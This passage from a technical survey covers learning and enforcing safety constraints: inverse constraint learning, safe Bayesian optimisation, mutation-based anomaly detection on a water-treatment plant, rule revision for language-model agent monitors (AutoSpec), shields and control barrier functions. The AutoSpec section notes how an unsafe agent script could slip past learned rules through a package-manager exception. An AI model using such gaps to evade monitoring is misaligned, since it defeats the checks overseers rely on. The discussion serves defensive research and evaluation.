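Methods based on Kim's game let the learner try out policies, some of which break the constraint before the learner has found it. This is harmless in a simulator but not on a real machine. Offline methods use only fixed records, but the main one, ICSDICE, needs a second set of records from policies that may have broken the constraint.

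In *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) replace those records with simulations. Their method, CF-KKT, first learns a model of the machine's movements from the safe demonstrations. It then takes a short section of a demonstration, changes the expert's actions at random and uses the model to predict the result. If the altered version gets more reward than the expert did, including an estimate of the reward still to come, CF-KKT treats it as evidence of a forbidden state.

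A lemma justifies this inference. Suppose the expert's trace is the best possible one under the constraint, and the predictions and the estimate of future reward are exact. Then any alternative with higher reward must break the constraint at some step. Otherwise the expert could have followed the alternative, continued in the best permitted way and received more reward, so its trace would not have been the best.

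The lemma guarantees only that some step is forbidden, whereas CF-KKT raises the cost of the whole simulated section. This was a reasonable approximation in tests on five simulated walking and running robots. Depending on the robot, 92% to 100% of the selected sections contained a violation, and 75% to 100% of the states in them were forbidden. The sections must be long enough for the consequences to appear. In one task, where a robot had to stay ahead of a certain position, none of the selected sections broke the limit at the first step, but 83% had by the last.

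Using only simulated alternatives, the method rejected every movement in a separate set of records, although the true constraints allowed between 26% and 77% of them. CF-KKT therefore adds the *Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions*, which hold at the best solution of a constrained problem. Roughly, they imply that if an agent could do better by going slightly further but doesn't, a constraint must apply exactly at that point. Used alone, the KKT conditions usually produced constraints that were too loose. Combining them with simulated alternatives brought the share of allowed movements much closer to the correct value.

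Zhang and colleagues compared the learned constraints with the true ones in four simulated mazes. They divided the area that the learned and true unsafe regions share by the area that at least one of them covers. This overlap averaged 0.707 for CF-KKT and 0.425 for ICSDICE. For every method, they marked the 15% of positions with the highest scores as unsafe, so the comparison tests how well each method ranks positions but not whether it can find the right cut-off.

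On the five robots, policies trained with CF-KKT's constraints committed between 34.6% and 96.8% fewer violations than those trained with ICSDICE's. Some still committed many, such as the two-legged walker's policy, which broke the speed limit in an average of 74 of 1,000 steps, compared with 170 with ICSDICE's constraints. CF-KKT learned its constraints from safe data alone, but the policies in this comparison also learned from the records that may contain violations, so the experiment does not show that the whole process works without unsafe data.

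CF-KKT also requires the reward function, including how the reward changes with small changes in the robot's movements. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward with a learned approximation trained to match those changes in reward, the average number of violations rose on three of the five robots' tasks and fell slightly on the other two. When they trained it to match only the reward's value, violations were higher on every task and exceeded ICSDICE's on two. Errors in the learned model of the robot's movements also matter, because the alternatives take the robot away from the demonstrations it was trained on.

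If an engineer already knows the form of the constraint and only one number is missing, a single demonstration can be enough to estimate it. In such a test, Zhang and colleagues estimated a position limit of −3.0 as −2.98 for one robot and as −2.05 for another, whose demonstration was further from optimal.

### Other ways to read avoidance

Most of these methods store the constraint in a neural network, which an engineer can't easily check. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) produces logical rules instead. For the cart, such a rule could be "x ≤ 6, or x ≤ 8 and v ≤ 2, or x ≤ 9 and v ≤ 1", which describes the safe set exactly. An engineer who knows the brakes could check each part separately.

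Some constraints concern the order of events, such as washing a knife after cutting raw meat and before cutting bread. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) uses the same kind of game as Kim and colleagues, but searches for temporal logic formulas in the outer problem. The learner can then infer a rule that can't be identified from any single state, if the formula's basic statements describe the relevant events.

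An agent can also learn from a partner that knows about a hazard. *Inverse Safety Filtering* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) infers constraints from other agents' safety filters, so that agents can coordinate without a central controller. A safety filter, like a shield, changes an action only when that action would be unsafe. Suppose a partner's cart normally holds its speed but brakes at (7,2). If an observer knows that the partner intended to hold its speed, the correction suggests that (9,2) is unsafe. Without knowing the intention, the observer can't tell a correction from an ordinary decision to slow down.

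A learner can sometimes infer constraints from the state of its environment, without observing any behaviour. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) consider a robot that enters a room with an intact vase in the middle. People have been walking through the room for some time, and if they didn't care about the vase, someone would probably have knocked it over. The robot can therefore infer that it should walk around the vase too. This inference requires a model of how people's actions affect the room and an estimate of how long they have been there. A vase on a high shelf would be intact whether or not anyone cared about it, so its condition provides little evidence of what people want.

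### Mistaken and uninformed demonstrators

All of these inferences except CoCoRL's assume that demonstrators avoid a better path because it is forbidden, but the demonstrators may not know about it. On the small grid, someone who believes that M is a wall will walk around it just like someone who knows that it is dangerous.

More trips by the same person do not solve this problem. Suppose there is a 10% chance that M is forbidden, and a 10% chance that any given person does not know about the direct route. After many trips around M by one person, luck is no longer a plausible explanation, but ignorance still is. The probability that M is forbidden is then

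0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 53%.

If three people avoid M independently, the second term in the denominator becomes 0.9 × 0.1³, and the probability rises to 99%. But if all three learned the route from the same colleague, their choices count as one observation, and the probability stays at 53%.

A learner can also be wrong about what the demonstrators want. If they take the top route because they like the view, a learner that assumes they want the shortest route will infer a constraint that does not exist. Scobee and Sastry's recordings of people in the empty room are a good safeguard against this error, because they show how people behave when there is nothing to avoid. An engineer could record how the operator drives on a stretch of track without a road crossing. If the operator stays at speed 2 there too, the road is not the reason for that speed.

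Ignorance of a danger causes the opposite error. A demonstrator who does not know that M is slippery may cross it many times without falling. Scobee and Sastry's method will then never forbid M, and CoCoRL will count the crossings as safe behaviour. Avoidance provides no evidence here, so the learner needs a record of harm, such as a labelled fall or a sensor reading that shows how close the demonstrator came to falling.

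## Learning limits from measured safety signals and labelled examples

A record of harm can show that a constraint is too loose, which safe examples never do. For example, the interval limits learned from the cautious operator's log allow the doomed state (9,2). One record of a cart that braked there and still rolled onto the road shows that these limits are wrong.

Evidence is easiest to get from a sensor that measures how far a system is from harm, because nothing has to go wrong first. Simulated faults require computing time and the work of building a simulator. Human labels take people's time, and real accidents cause damage.

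### Measured margins

Suppose a robot works near a furnace, and its electronics tolerate at most 60 °C. Its thermometer reads 55 °C, which leaves a margin of 5 degrees. If the temperature rises by at most 2 degrees per metre in any direction, every place within 2.5 metres is safe, even if the robot has never been there. In general, if the margin is m and shrinks by at most L per metre, every place within m/L metres is safe. L is called a *Lipschitz constant*.

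The robot can then move to the edge of the certified area, take another reading and extend the area. Suppose the temperature actually rises by 1 degree per metre toward the furnace, so that it reaches 60 °C after 5 metres.

| Position of reading | Temperature | Margin | Certified up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 55 °C | 5 | 2.5 m |
| 2.5 m | 57.5 °C | 2.5 | 3.75 m |
| 3.75 m | 58.75 °C | 1.25 | 4.375 m |

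Each step halves the remaining distance, so the robot gets ever closer to the limit without crossing it. A more cautious bound of 10 degrees per metre would also be safe, but would limit the first step to half a metre.

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) turned this idea into an algorithm called SafeOpt. It searches for the best setting, such as a pattern of electrical stimulation for a patient with a spinal cord injury, without ever trying one whose result falls below a threshold h. It must start from at least one setting known to be safe.

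Because measurements are noisy, SafeOpt uses a statistical model called a Gaussian process to calculate a range for each setting that probably contains the true result. Let ℓ(x) be the lower end of the range for a certified setting x. A new setting x′ is certified if

ℓ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where d is the distance between the two settings. Two kinds of certified setting are worth trying next: those that might be the best, and those whose results might certify new settings. SafeOpt tries the one with the widest range, since it has the most to learn there.

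Sui and colleagues prove that, with a chosen probability, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting and eventually comes close to the best setting it can certify as safe from its starting point. SafeOpt may never find the best setting overall. If the furnace separates the robot from a cool corner, the robot can't certify that corner as safe because no chain of safe readings leads there.

One test of SafeOpt used data from 351 stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries. SafeOpt explored a large share of the settings that could be certified as safe, while an ordinary optimiser soon chose one below the safety threshold. In another test, the algorithms recommended films and had to avoid any that the user would rate below average. For one user, the ordinary optimiser's fourth recommendation broke this rule, while SafeOpt's first four were all acceptable.

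*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends SafeOpt to systems with several constraints, each with its own measured margin. For example, a robot with limits on temperature and tilt may try a new setting only if it is certified safe for both, although the two certificates can come from different earlier trials.

The margin also has to account for braking distance. At (7,3), the cart is still three cells from the road but can no longer stop in time. A useful margin is 9 − x − v(v−1)/2, where the last term is the braking distance. This margin is −1 at (7,3). SafeOpt avoids this difficulty because its trials do not affect one another. For the cart, a trial would be a whole trip with a chosen braking point, and the margin would be the distance left when the cart has stopped.

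### When the bound is wrong

Suppose the furnace door is open, and the temperature rises by 1 degree per metre for the first 2 metres but by 10 degrees per metre after that. The bound of 2 degrees per metre still certifies 2.5 metres from the first reading of 55 °C. If the robot takes its next reading there, it measures 62 °C, having crossed the limit at 2.3 metres. The thermometer and the arithmetic were both correct, but the temperature rose faster than the bound allowed.

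Smaller steps could have exposed the error in time. The temperature is 57 °C at 2 metres and 58 °C at 2.1 metres, a rise of 1 degree where the bound allows only 0.2. A robot should therefore compare its readings and stop if any two contradict the bound. But readings that agree with the bound don't prove that it is correct, because the temperature may rise faster over the next few centimetres.

*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026), which applies cautious exploration to an agent moving between states, notes that this bound, a Lipschitz constant, can be more intuitive to estimate from data than the alternative assumptions. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, object that such estimates are unsuitable when no violation is acceptable, because the readings they require must already be safe. This objection is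 convincing for a robot beside an unfamiliar furnace. It would be better to derive a bound from the furnace's maximum power and the layout of the room, though *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) warns that finding a valid bound is "not trivial" in practice.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that nobody can certify a policy as safe without structural assumptions about how the environment behaves. The slope bound is one such assumption. Like the candidate language in the elimination method, it determines what a learner can infer about unvisited states from a safe observation.

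SafeOpt also assumes a known upper limit on the function's *RKHS norm*, which roughly measures how complicated the function is, and uses that limit to set the width of its ranges. This assumption is even harder to check. Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive such a limit from realistic knowledge about a system, and they found that existing implementations used rule-of-thumb widths instead, which invalidates the guarantee.

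To test whether this matters, they ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a simulated function for each of three choices. The slope bound was valid in every run.

| How the width of the ranges was chosen | Runs with an unsafe trial |
|---|---|
| Rule of thumb | 2,862 |
| Calculated from a norm of 2.5 (true value 10) | 1,338 |
| Calculated from the true norm | 0 |

The guarantee allows violations in at most 1% of runs, or 100 out of 10,000, so both of the invalid choices failed badly.

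Fiedler and colleagues therefore propose LoSBO, a variant that certifies settings directly from measurements. If a measurement can be wrong by at most E, LoSBO subtracts E from the measured safety margin and applies the slope bound. With a thermometer error of up to half a degree, a reading of 55 °C certifies (5 − 0.5)/2 = 2.25 metres. The Gaussian process only helps choose which certified setting to try next, so a poor model can slow the search but can't make it unsafe. If the slope and error bounds are correct, this guarantee is certain rather than probable. With the furnace door open, LoSBO would make the same mistake as before. Its 2.25 metres is only 5 centimetres short of the limit for an exact reading of 55 °C, and a reading of 54.5 °C would certify 2.5 metres.

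### Faults in simulated control software

Many systems have no sensor that measures the distance to harm. An engineer can instead introduce a fault into a simulated copy of the system and record what happens, knowing that something was wrong. The altered demonstrations in CF-KKT serve a similar purpose, but the learner has to infer which of them are forbidden.

*Learning from Mutants* (Chen, Poskitt and Sun, 2018) applied this idea to Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a small but working water-treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. Six controllers operate the plant's pumps and valves. An attacker who changes the controllers' software could make a tank overflow or a pump run dry. Chen and colleagues wanted to detect such changes from the water levels in five tanks.

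They used a simulator that runs the plant's control programs with an approximate model of water flow. Their method has five steps.

1. Run the original software for 30 minutes from each of 20 combinations of water levels, and record the levels every 5 milliseconds.
2. Make 700 copies of the software, each with one small random change, such as replacing ">" with "≥". Software testers call these copies *mutants*. Only 91 of them ever changed the water levels.
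3. Divide the recordings into pairs, each consisting of the five levels at one moment and the five levels 250 milliseconds later.
4. For each pair from a mutant, run the original software from the same starting levels. If it produces the same result, discard the pair, because the fault had no effect there. Otherwise, label the pair abnormal.
5. Train a classifier on 70% of the resulting 1.68 million pairs and test it on the rest.

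The best classifier labelled 91.05% of the test pairs correctly. It accepted 99.28% of the normal pairs and flagged 82.82% of the abnormal ones. These figures may be too high because Chen and colleagues split the pairs randomly between training and testing, so a test pair could come from the same run as a training pair and be only 5 milliseconds away.

The variety of faults made a large difference to accuracy. The pilot study, *Towards Learning and Verifying Invariants of Cyber-Physical Systems by Code Mutation* (Chen, Poskitt and Sun, 2016), used only six mutants, and a simple linear classifier was 98.41% accurate. On the larger and more varied set from 2018, a linear classifier was only 63.34% accurate. The most successful type of classifier also needed many mutants. Its accuracy was 63% with 300 mutants, 23 of which had an effect, and 90% with 500, 62 of which had an effect.

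Attacks that the classifier had not seen in training provide a better test. Chen and colleagues simulated 15 network attacks from an existing benchmark and created 40 new mutants that affected the water levels. They counted an attack as detected if the classifier flagged more than 85% of the pairs recorded after it began. By this standard, the classifier detected 32 of the mutants and 13 of the network attacks. In the other two network attacks, the attacker shifted a reported water level by only 1 millimetre per second. The classifier flagged over 99% of pairs once a pump or valve had reacted, so Chen and colleagues counted these attacks as eventually detected, bringing the total to 47 of 55. The eight mutants it missed had behaved almost like the original software.

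### What the statistical check tested

Chen and colleagues call the classifier an invariant and used *statistical model checking* to support this claim. They ran the original software from new starting levels, sampled pairs at random and tested whether the classifier accepted more than 91.04% of them. Each test continued until there was enough evidence for a decision, with the chance of an error set at 5%. The classifier passed all five tests.

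A classifier that may reject almost 9% of normal pairs is not an invariant in the usual sense. The check also used only normal pairs, so, as Chen and colleagues point out, a classifier that accepts everything would pass without detecting any attacks.

The labels also don't distinguish harmful from harmless behaviour. A mutant obeys the same simulated physics as the original, so a pair labelled abnormal shows only that the original software would have acted differently, not that a law of the environment was violated. The classifier has therefore learned a policy regularity of the controllers. It is useful for detecting tampering, but it would also raise alarms about a harmless software update. To learn a safety constraint from the same simulations, an engineer would have to label the runs in which a tank overflowed or a pump ran dry.

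Running mutants on the real plant would avoid errors in the simulated physics, but it could cause damage. The pilot study notes that a technician would have to be present, and it leaves open whether some class of mutations could be safe and informative.

### Revising rules with human labels

When an agent runs code or handles files, people can often judge harm more easily than a sensor can measure it. Users already make some of these judgments when they approve or reject an agent's actions. *AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses such judgments as labels to revise safety rules for language-model agents.

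AutoSpec starts with rules written by experts. A rule combines *predicates*, which are yes-or-no tests such as "this action deletes files" or "the robot is near a danger zone". A trace counts as unsafe if any rule applies to any of its steps. Each label covers a whole trace, so it doesn't identify which step caused the harm.

Experts also write the predicates, 16 to 24 for each domain. If a rule can require, exclude or ignore each of 24 predicates, there are 3²⁴ possible conditions, or about 282 billion, which is far too many to test one by one. AutoSpec narrows the search in four stages, which it repeats until no edit helps, the score reaches a target or it hits a limit on the number of rounds.

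1. **Find the mistakes.** AutoSpec applies the current rules to the labelled traces and collects the false alarms and the misses.
2. **Choose predicates.** *Inductive logic programming* searches for logical rules that explain examples. A solver looks for the smallest combination of predicates that is true of every missed trace and of no false alarm.
3. **Propose edits.** AutoSpec uses the chosen predicates to add a condition or an exception to a rule, or to add a new rule. It can also remove a condition.
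4. **Test the edits.** It applies each edited set of rules to all the labelled traces and keeps the best one if it scores higher than the current rules.

The score is *F1*, which equals 2C/(2C + A + M), where C is the number of unsafe traces caught, A the number of false alarms and M the number of misses. It is 1 if there are no mistakes. If two edits have the same F1, AutoSpec chooses the one whose alarms are more often correct.

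### One rule through two edits

Ma and colleagues illustrate the process with 10 unsafe and 15 safe traces and a rule that flags every network call. In the first round, AutoSpec finds false alarms on nine scripts that use a package manager, a tool that downloads and installs software. It changes the rule to "a network call, unless it comes from a package manager". The new rule catches nine of the ten unsafe traces and three quarters of its alarms are correct, so three false alarms remain and F1 is 18/(18 + 3 + 1) = 0.82.

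The tenth unsafe script steals credentials but reaches the network through another program, so the network-call predicate doesn't detect it. The solver finds that this script both reads credentials and contacts an external host, and that no false alarm does both. AutoSpec adds this combination as a second rule. If the new rule causes no further false alarms, F1 rises to 20/(20 + 3) = 0.87, and AutoSpec accepts the edit.

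A rule applies to one step at a time, but Ma and colleagues say that the script in this example reads the credentials and contacts the host at different steps. The new rule can therefore work only if at least one of its predicates tracks earlier steps. Ma and colleagues allow such predicates, but an expert has to write them, just as someone has to add the previous colour to the state before a learner can find the traffic-light rule.

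The exception for package managers also deserves scrutiny, because it is based on harmless scripts and nothing in the example shows that package managers are always harmless. A script that used one to upload private files would pass both rules as long as it didn't read credentials. An expert can notice this because the rule is readable. In a study by Ma and colleagues, ten practitioners preferred AutoSpec's rules to a language model's explanations in 101 of 120 comparisons, with the other 19 tied. The difference was largest for how easily they could modify the rules.

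F1 weights misses and false alarms equally. Suppose a rule catches all ten unsafe traces and raises five false alarms, for an F1 of 0.80. An exception that removes the false alarms but lets one unsafe trace through would raise F1 to 0.95, so AutoSpec would rank the edited rule above the current one. The elimination method would never accept a miss in exchange for fewer false alarms. An engineer who considers misses much worse than false alarms could reject any edit that creates a new miss.

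### How well the revised rules generalise

Ma and colleagues tested AutoSpec on 291 labelled traces, 191 from agents that run Python code and 100 from simulated household robots.

| Rules | F1, code | F1, household |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' original rules | 0.698 | 0.493 |
| AutoSpec, main result | 0.980 | 0.933 |
| AutoSpec, tested on a separate 30% of traces | 0.957 | 0.842 |

The experts' rules for code caught almost every unsafe trace but raised 31 false alarms, while their rules for the household robots raised no false alarms but missed 35 of the 52 unsafe traces. AutoSpec reached its main results after four rounds for code and five for the household robots. The code run started from a deliberately weak rule that never applied, and the household run stopped because it reached its limit on rounds.

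Ma and colleagues say their main results come from traces that AutoSpec had not used to revise the rules, but their numbers don't support this. The same F1 scores, 0.980 and 0.933, appear in a separate analysis of the traces used for revision. The household results also include all 52 unsafe traces in the dataset, which leaves none to learn from. For code, the reported error counts imply 48 unsafe traces for AutoSpec but only 38 for each of the other methods, so the methods don't seem to have been tested on the same traces.

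The last row of the table is more reliable because AutoSpec learned its rules from a random 70% of the traces, and Ma and colleagues tested them on the remaining 30%. The learned rules still did much better than the experts' rules did in the main comparison. In the household domain, however, the learned rules missed about one unsafe trace in nine, and one in five of their alarms was false. The test included only about 30 household traces, so a few different traces could change these figures noticeably.

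Ma and colleagues may also have made the code domain easier by how they collected the traces. They took the unsafe traces from a benchmark of risky programs but had a language model write the safe ones, with instructions to resemble the unsafe categories without triggering the security predicates. Real users don't write code with those predicates in mind. The safe traces were still not trivial, since the experts' rules raised 31 false alarms on them.

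With labels of both kinds, the counting argument for the elimination method covers misses as well as false alarms, and it suggests how much data this stronger guarantee would need. A learner that builds one condition from 24 predicates needs (24 ln 3 + ln 20)/0.05, or about 590, independent traces to keep the total error below 5% with 95% confidence, and the condition must fit every trace. AutoSpec had 191 and 100 traces, and it can combine several conditions, which increases the number needed.

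### Rules taken from documents and developers

Other systems for language-model agents are given their rules instead of inferring them from behaviour. ShieldAgent takes its rules from policy documents, and Agent-C uses rules specified by developers. AutoSpec also starts with experts' rules, which it then revises.

A written rule can forbid a harm that has never happened, and because it isn't learned from a log, it can't copy an accidental habit recorded there. But the people who write the rules may leave something out, and their rules did not cover two thirds of the unsafe household traces. A written rule also won't change when users reject its decisions. AutoSpec can correct such mistakes only if the experts' predicates describe the hazard, although Ma and colleagues point out that the mistakes remaining after it finishes show where a new predicate would help.

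### Learning from accidents

Real accidents show what harm looks like without a simulator or anyone's judgment, but in most systems they are too harmful or expensive to cause on purpose. However, Fiedler and colleagues note that if a robot can crash without damage, a few crashes may be acceptable because they allow bolder exploration and lead to better policies. SafeOpt would restrict exploration more than necessary for such a robot.

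An accident report has to include the actions as well as the states. Suppose a cart holds its speed at (8,2) and rolls onto the road at (10,2). A learner that labels the last state before every crash as unsafe would forbid (8,2). But the crash shows only that holding speed there was a mistake, because the operator could have stopped by braking.

A crash in which the operator did everything possible is more informative. Suppose the cart speeds up from (4,2) to (7,3), and the operator then brakes as hard as possible but passes through (9,2) and ends up on the road at (10,1). Since no other action would have stopped the cart sooner, both (7,3) and (9,2) are doomed. If the learner also knows that starting closer to the road at the same speed can't help, it can infer that (8,3) and (9,3) are doomed too. It has then identified, from one accident, all four doomed states that a cart can reach, none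 of which appeared in a year of safe trips.

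## Using a learned invariant to limit what an agent can reach

An agent can't break an environment law, so enforcing one doesn't restrict the agent further. A shield that kept the cart out of every state with x < v(v+1)/2 would never block an action, because no action leads to such a state. The cart could still reach the road and the same 30 states short of it.

A program that computes the cart's safe set can also use laws to skip ten of the 40 conceivable states. Laws help detect faults too. If a reading puts the cart at x = 2 with speed 3, which the laws rule out, either a sensor is wrong or the model is, perhaps because someone has fitted a stronger motor. A controller that receives such a reading should stop relying on it and brake.

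Only a safety constraint can change which states an agent can reach, and only once something enforces it. An engineer can enforce it by adding a penalty to the agent's reward, adding a constraint to its planning, or installing a shield or a control barrier function that corrects its actions.

### Penalties and planning constraints

Suppose an agent earns one point for every cell the cart covers, and the track continues for 20 cells past x = 9. A penalty of 15 points for entering the road will not stop the agent, because driving on still earns it 5 points more than stopping. A penalty of 25 points makes stopping the better choice.

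In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, so even if the penalty is large enough, the agent may have to drive onto the road to discover it. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) add in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the agent isn't guaranteed to choose safely after training either. Some training methods measure harm separately from reward and limit its average, but an agent that crashes on one trip in 200 still satisfies a limit of one in 100.

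An agent can reject every plan that enters a forbidden state, but only if it has a model of its actions and plans far enough ahead. From (4,2), speeding up and then braking takes the cart through (7,3) to (9,2). This two-step plan stays off the road, so the agent must plan a third step to foresee the crash.

### Shields

A shield is separate from the agent and doesn't depend on how the agent learns or on its objective. Könighofer and colleagues distinguish two designs. A *pre-shield* gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A *post-shield* checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe.

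A pre-shield leaves the final choice to the agent, but the learning algorithm must be able to accept a list of allowed actions. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates a model from a simulated gridworld, computes the risk of every action and applies the list at each training step. A post-shield is easier to add to an existing agent, but it needs a way to choose a replacement for an unsafe action.

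At (4,2), for example, an agent might propose speeding up to (7,3), when holding speed and braking are both safe. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) mentions taking the nearest safe action, which here is holding speed. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) write in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* that shields commonly choose a safe action at random or use a fixed fallback, ignoring the effect on later reward. Their shield simulates safe continuations and uses the predicted rewards to choose an action.

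A shield that replaces actions can mislead an agent that is still learning. If the agent proposes speeding up and the shield holds the speed instead, the agent may credit the good result to speeding up. Könighofer and colleagues recommend assigning the reward to the action the shield took.

The agent can also receive a penalty for the attempt. In *A Runtime Monitoring Framework to Enforce Invariants on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Mallozzi, Castellano and colleagues combined blocking with such penalties and tested the combination in 150 randomly generated gridworlds. Their system blocked every violation, and agents learned up to 55% faster than without it. The researchers had written correct invariants by hand, so the test did not measure how well the system would work with learned ones.

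### Dead ends

The simplest shield for the cart blocks any action whose next state has x ≥ 10. The cart can still reach all 30 states short of the road, including the four doomed ones. Three of these, (9,2), (8,3) and (9,3), are *dead ends*, where the shield blocks every action. At the fourth, (7,3), the shield still allows braking, which leads to (9,2).

Blocking every action does not stop a moving cart. If the controller then leaves the speed unchanged at (9,2), the cart enters the road at speed 2, whereas braking would at least have slowed it to 1.

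The table compares this shield with shields that enforce other constraints.

| Enforced constraint | Reachable states | Doomed states | Dead ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 9 | 30 | 4 | 3 |
| x ≤ 9 and v ≤ 2 | 26 | 1 | 1 |
| the safe set, x + v(v−1)/2 ≤ 9 | 26 | 0 | 0 |

The interval constraint and the safe set both leave 26 states, but the interval constraint excludes the safe state (6,3) and includes the dead end (9,2). Counting the reachable states therefore does not show whether a shield is safe.

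A shield must always leave the agent at least one safe action, so it has to keep the agent within a set of states where every state has an action after which the agent is still in the set. Control theorists call this a *controlled invariant set*, and the safe set is the largest such set that contains no failure states.

Könighofer and colleagues describe how to compute it. The program starts with the failure set and adds every state from which all actions lead into the set. If wind or another agent can interfere, it also adds states from which the interference could force the agent into the set, whatever the agent does. It repeats this until there are no more states to add. For the cart, the first round adds (9,2), (8,3) and (9,3), the second adds (7,3), and the third adds none.

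The same procedure can repair a learned constraint, starting from the states the constraint forbids instead of from the failure set. For the interval constraint, the first round adds (9,2) and the second adds nothing, which leaves 25 reachable states and no dead ends. This works for any learned constraint that forbids the whole failure set, provided the model of the actions is correct. A learner with such a model therefore doesn't need to discover the doomed states from examples. But the procedure only adds forbidden states, so the false alarm at (6,3) remains.

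If the procedure adds the agent's starting state, no shield can guarantee safety. Könighofer and colleagues say the practical solution is then to lower the safety requirements, if possible.

### A fallback program with a proof

Listing every state is impossible when positions and speeds can be any real number. In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Zhu, Xiong and colleagues instead start with a fallback program and prove that it keeps the system safe.

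One example from Zhu and colleagues is an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor has to keep upright. A neural network controls the motor well but is too complicated to verify, so they search for a much simpler program that imitates it. The program sets the motor's action to −12.05η − 5.87ω, where η is the rod's angle and ω is its angular velocity. If the rod leans to one side and is still moving that way, the program pushes it back.

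A solver then looks for a function E of the state that meets three conditions:

- E is positive in every unsafe state.
- E is zero or negative in every starting state.
- E never increases while the simple program is in control.

The statement E ≤ 0 is then an inductive invariant of the pendulum under this program. The shield lets the neural network take any action whose next state satisfies E ≤ 0. If the network outputs any other action, the simple program acts instead. Since E ≤ 0 still holds in the current state, the third condition guarantees that the program's action keeps it true, so a safe action is always available.

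Zhu and colleagues tested the shield after tightening the pendulum's limits on angle and angular velocity from 90 to 30 degrees, without retraining the network. In 1,000 simulated runs without a shield, the pendulum entered the unsafe region 41 times. A shield built for the new limits prevented all 41 violations and overrode only 414 of 5 million decisions.

The proof requires equations for the pendulum's motion. It covers only the states from which this particular fallback program stays safe, and a better one might stay safe from more states. For the cart, braking is the best possible fallback, so it yields the whole safe set.

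### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* B assigns a number to each state, with B ≥ 0 for the states in which the system should remain. It limits how fast this number may fall. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, use the standard definition for a system whose state s changes at the rate f(s) + g(s)u, where u is the control input, such as a motor's force. In every state with B ≥ 0, and in a margin just outside, some available u must satisfy

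∇B(s) · (f(s) + g(s)u) + α(B(s)) ≥ 0.

The first term is the rate at which B changes under the control u. The function α is increasing and zero at B = 0. Far from the boundary, B may therefore fall quickly, but at the boundary it may not fall at all. If the system starts with B ≥ 0 and its controls always satisfy the condition, B stays at or above zero forever. (The theorem also requires the controls to vary smoothly enough with the state and the slope of B not to vanish at the boundary.)

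At each step, the controller looks for the smallest correction to the control u_ref that the agent wanted:

minimise ‖u − u_ref‖, subject to the condition above.

This problem is fast to solve because the condition is linear in u.

Suppose a robot drives toward a wall and can change its speed u instantly. Let B be its distance from the wall in metres, and let α(B) = 0.5B. B falls at the rate u, so the condition becomes u ≤ 0.5B. A command to drive at 1.5 metres per second is allowed 4 metres from the wall, where the limit is 2 metres per second. At 2 metres the controller reduces the speed to 1 metre per second, and at 1 metre to 0.5 metres per second. The robot slows down as it approaches and never touches the wall.

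For a vehicle that needs time to brake, B must also subtract the braking distance. A suitable function is B = d − v²/(2a), where d is the distance to the wall, v is the vehicle's speed and a is its greatest deceleration. The cart's safety margin, 9 − x − v(v−1)/2, has the same form. The table shows how much each action reduces it.

| Action at speed v | Reduction in margin |
|---|---|
| Speed up | 2v + 1 |
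| Hold speed | v |
| Brake (v ≥ 1) | 0 |

At (4,2) the margin is 4. Speeding up would reduce it by 5, so it is unsafe, while holding speed would reduce it by 2 and is safe. Braking never reduces the margin, and a stationary cart can stay where it is, so a cart with a margin of zero or more always has a safe action.

### What each method needs and guarantees

| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees |
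|---|---|---|
| Penalty | a penalty larger than any gain from the harm | no individual action is certain to be safe |
| Planning constraint | forbidden states and a model of the actions | the plan avoids the forbidden states for as far ahead as it looks |
| Shield | a controlled invariant set and a model of the actions | the agent stays in the set, even during training |
| Control barrier function | equations of motion and a valid function B | the system stays where B ≥ 0 |

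The last three guarantees depend on a correct model and a correct reading of the current state. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can't ensure that a camera system identifies an object correctly. They also report that shields can handle models with billions of states but that some real applications may need far more. An engineer can shrink the model by leaving out whatever doesn't affect safety, such as an aircraft's destination.

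### When outcomes are uncertain

A shield that forbids every action with any risk may leave an agent unable to do its job. Many shields therefore use a model that gives a probability for each outcome, and they allow an action if the risk of harm within a fixed number of steps is low enough. They calculate this risk by assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible after that action.

The assumption can make the total risk much larger than the limit. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, an agent takes four steps, choosing at each one between a safe action and an action with a 10% risk of harm. The limit on the total risk over all four steps is 10%. The shield allows the risky action at every step because the agent could choose the safe one from then on. An agent that takes the risky action every time has a 34% chance of harm (1 − 0.9⁴). A shield could instead track the risks already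 taken, but Könighofer and colleagues note that this is harder to compute and tends to be too cautious.

Allowing some risk can still be worthwhile. Könighofer and colleagues simulated a delivery drone that the wind sometimes pushed off course, and tested shields with risk limits of 0%, 3% and 5% over 20 steps. Stricter limits led to fewer violations during training. With a limit of 0%, the drone learned to fly a long way around a building, while the other two shields let it take a shorter path between buildings. Agents with these two shields learned faster and received more reward than agents with the strictest shield or no shield.

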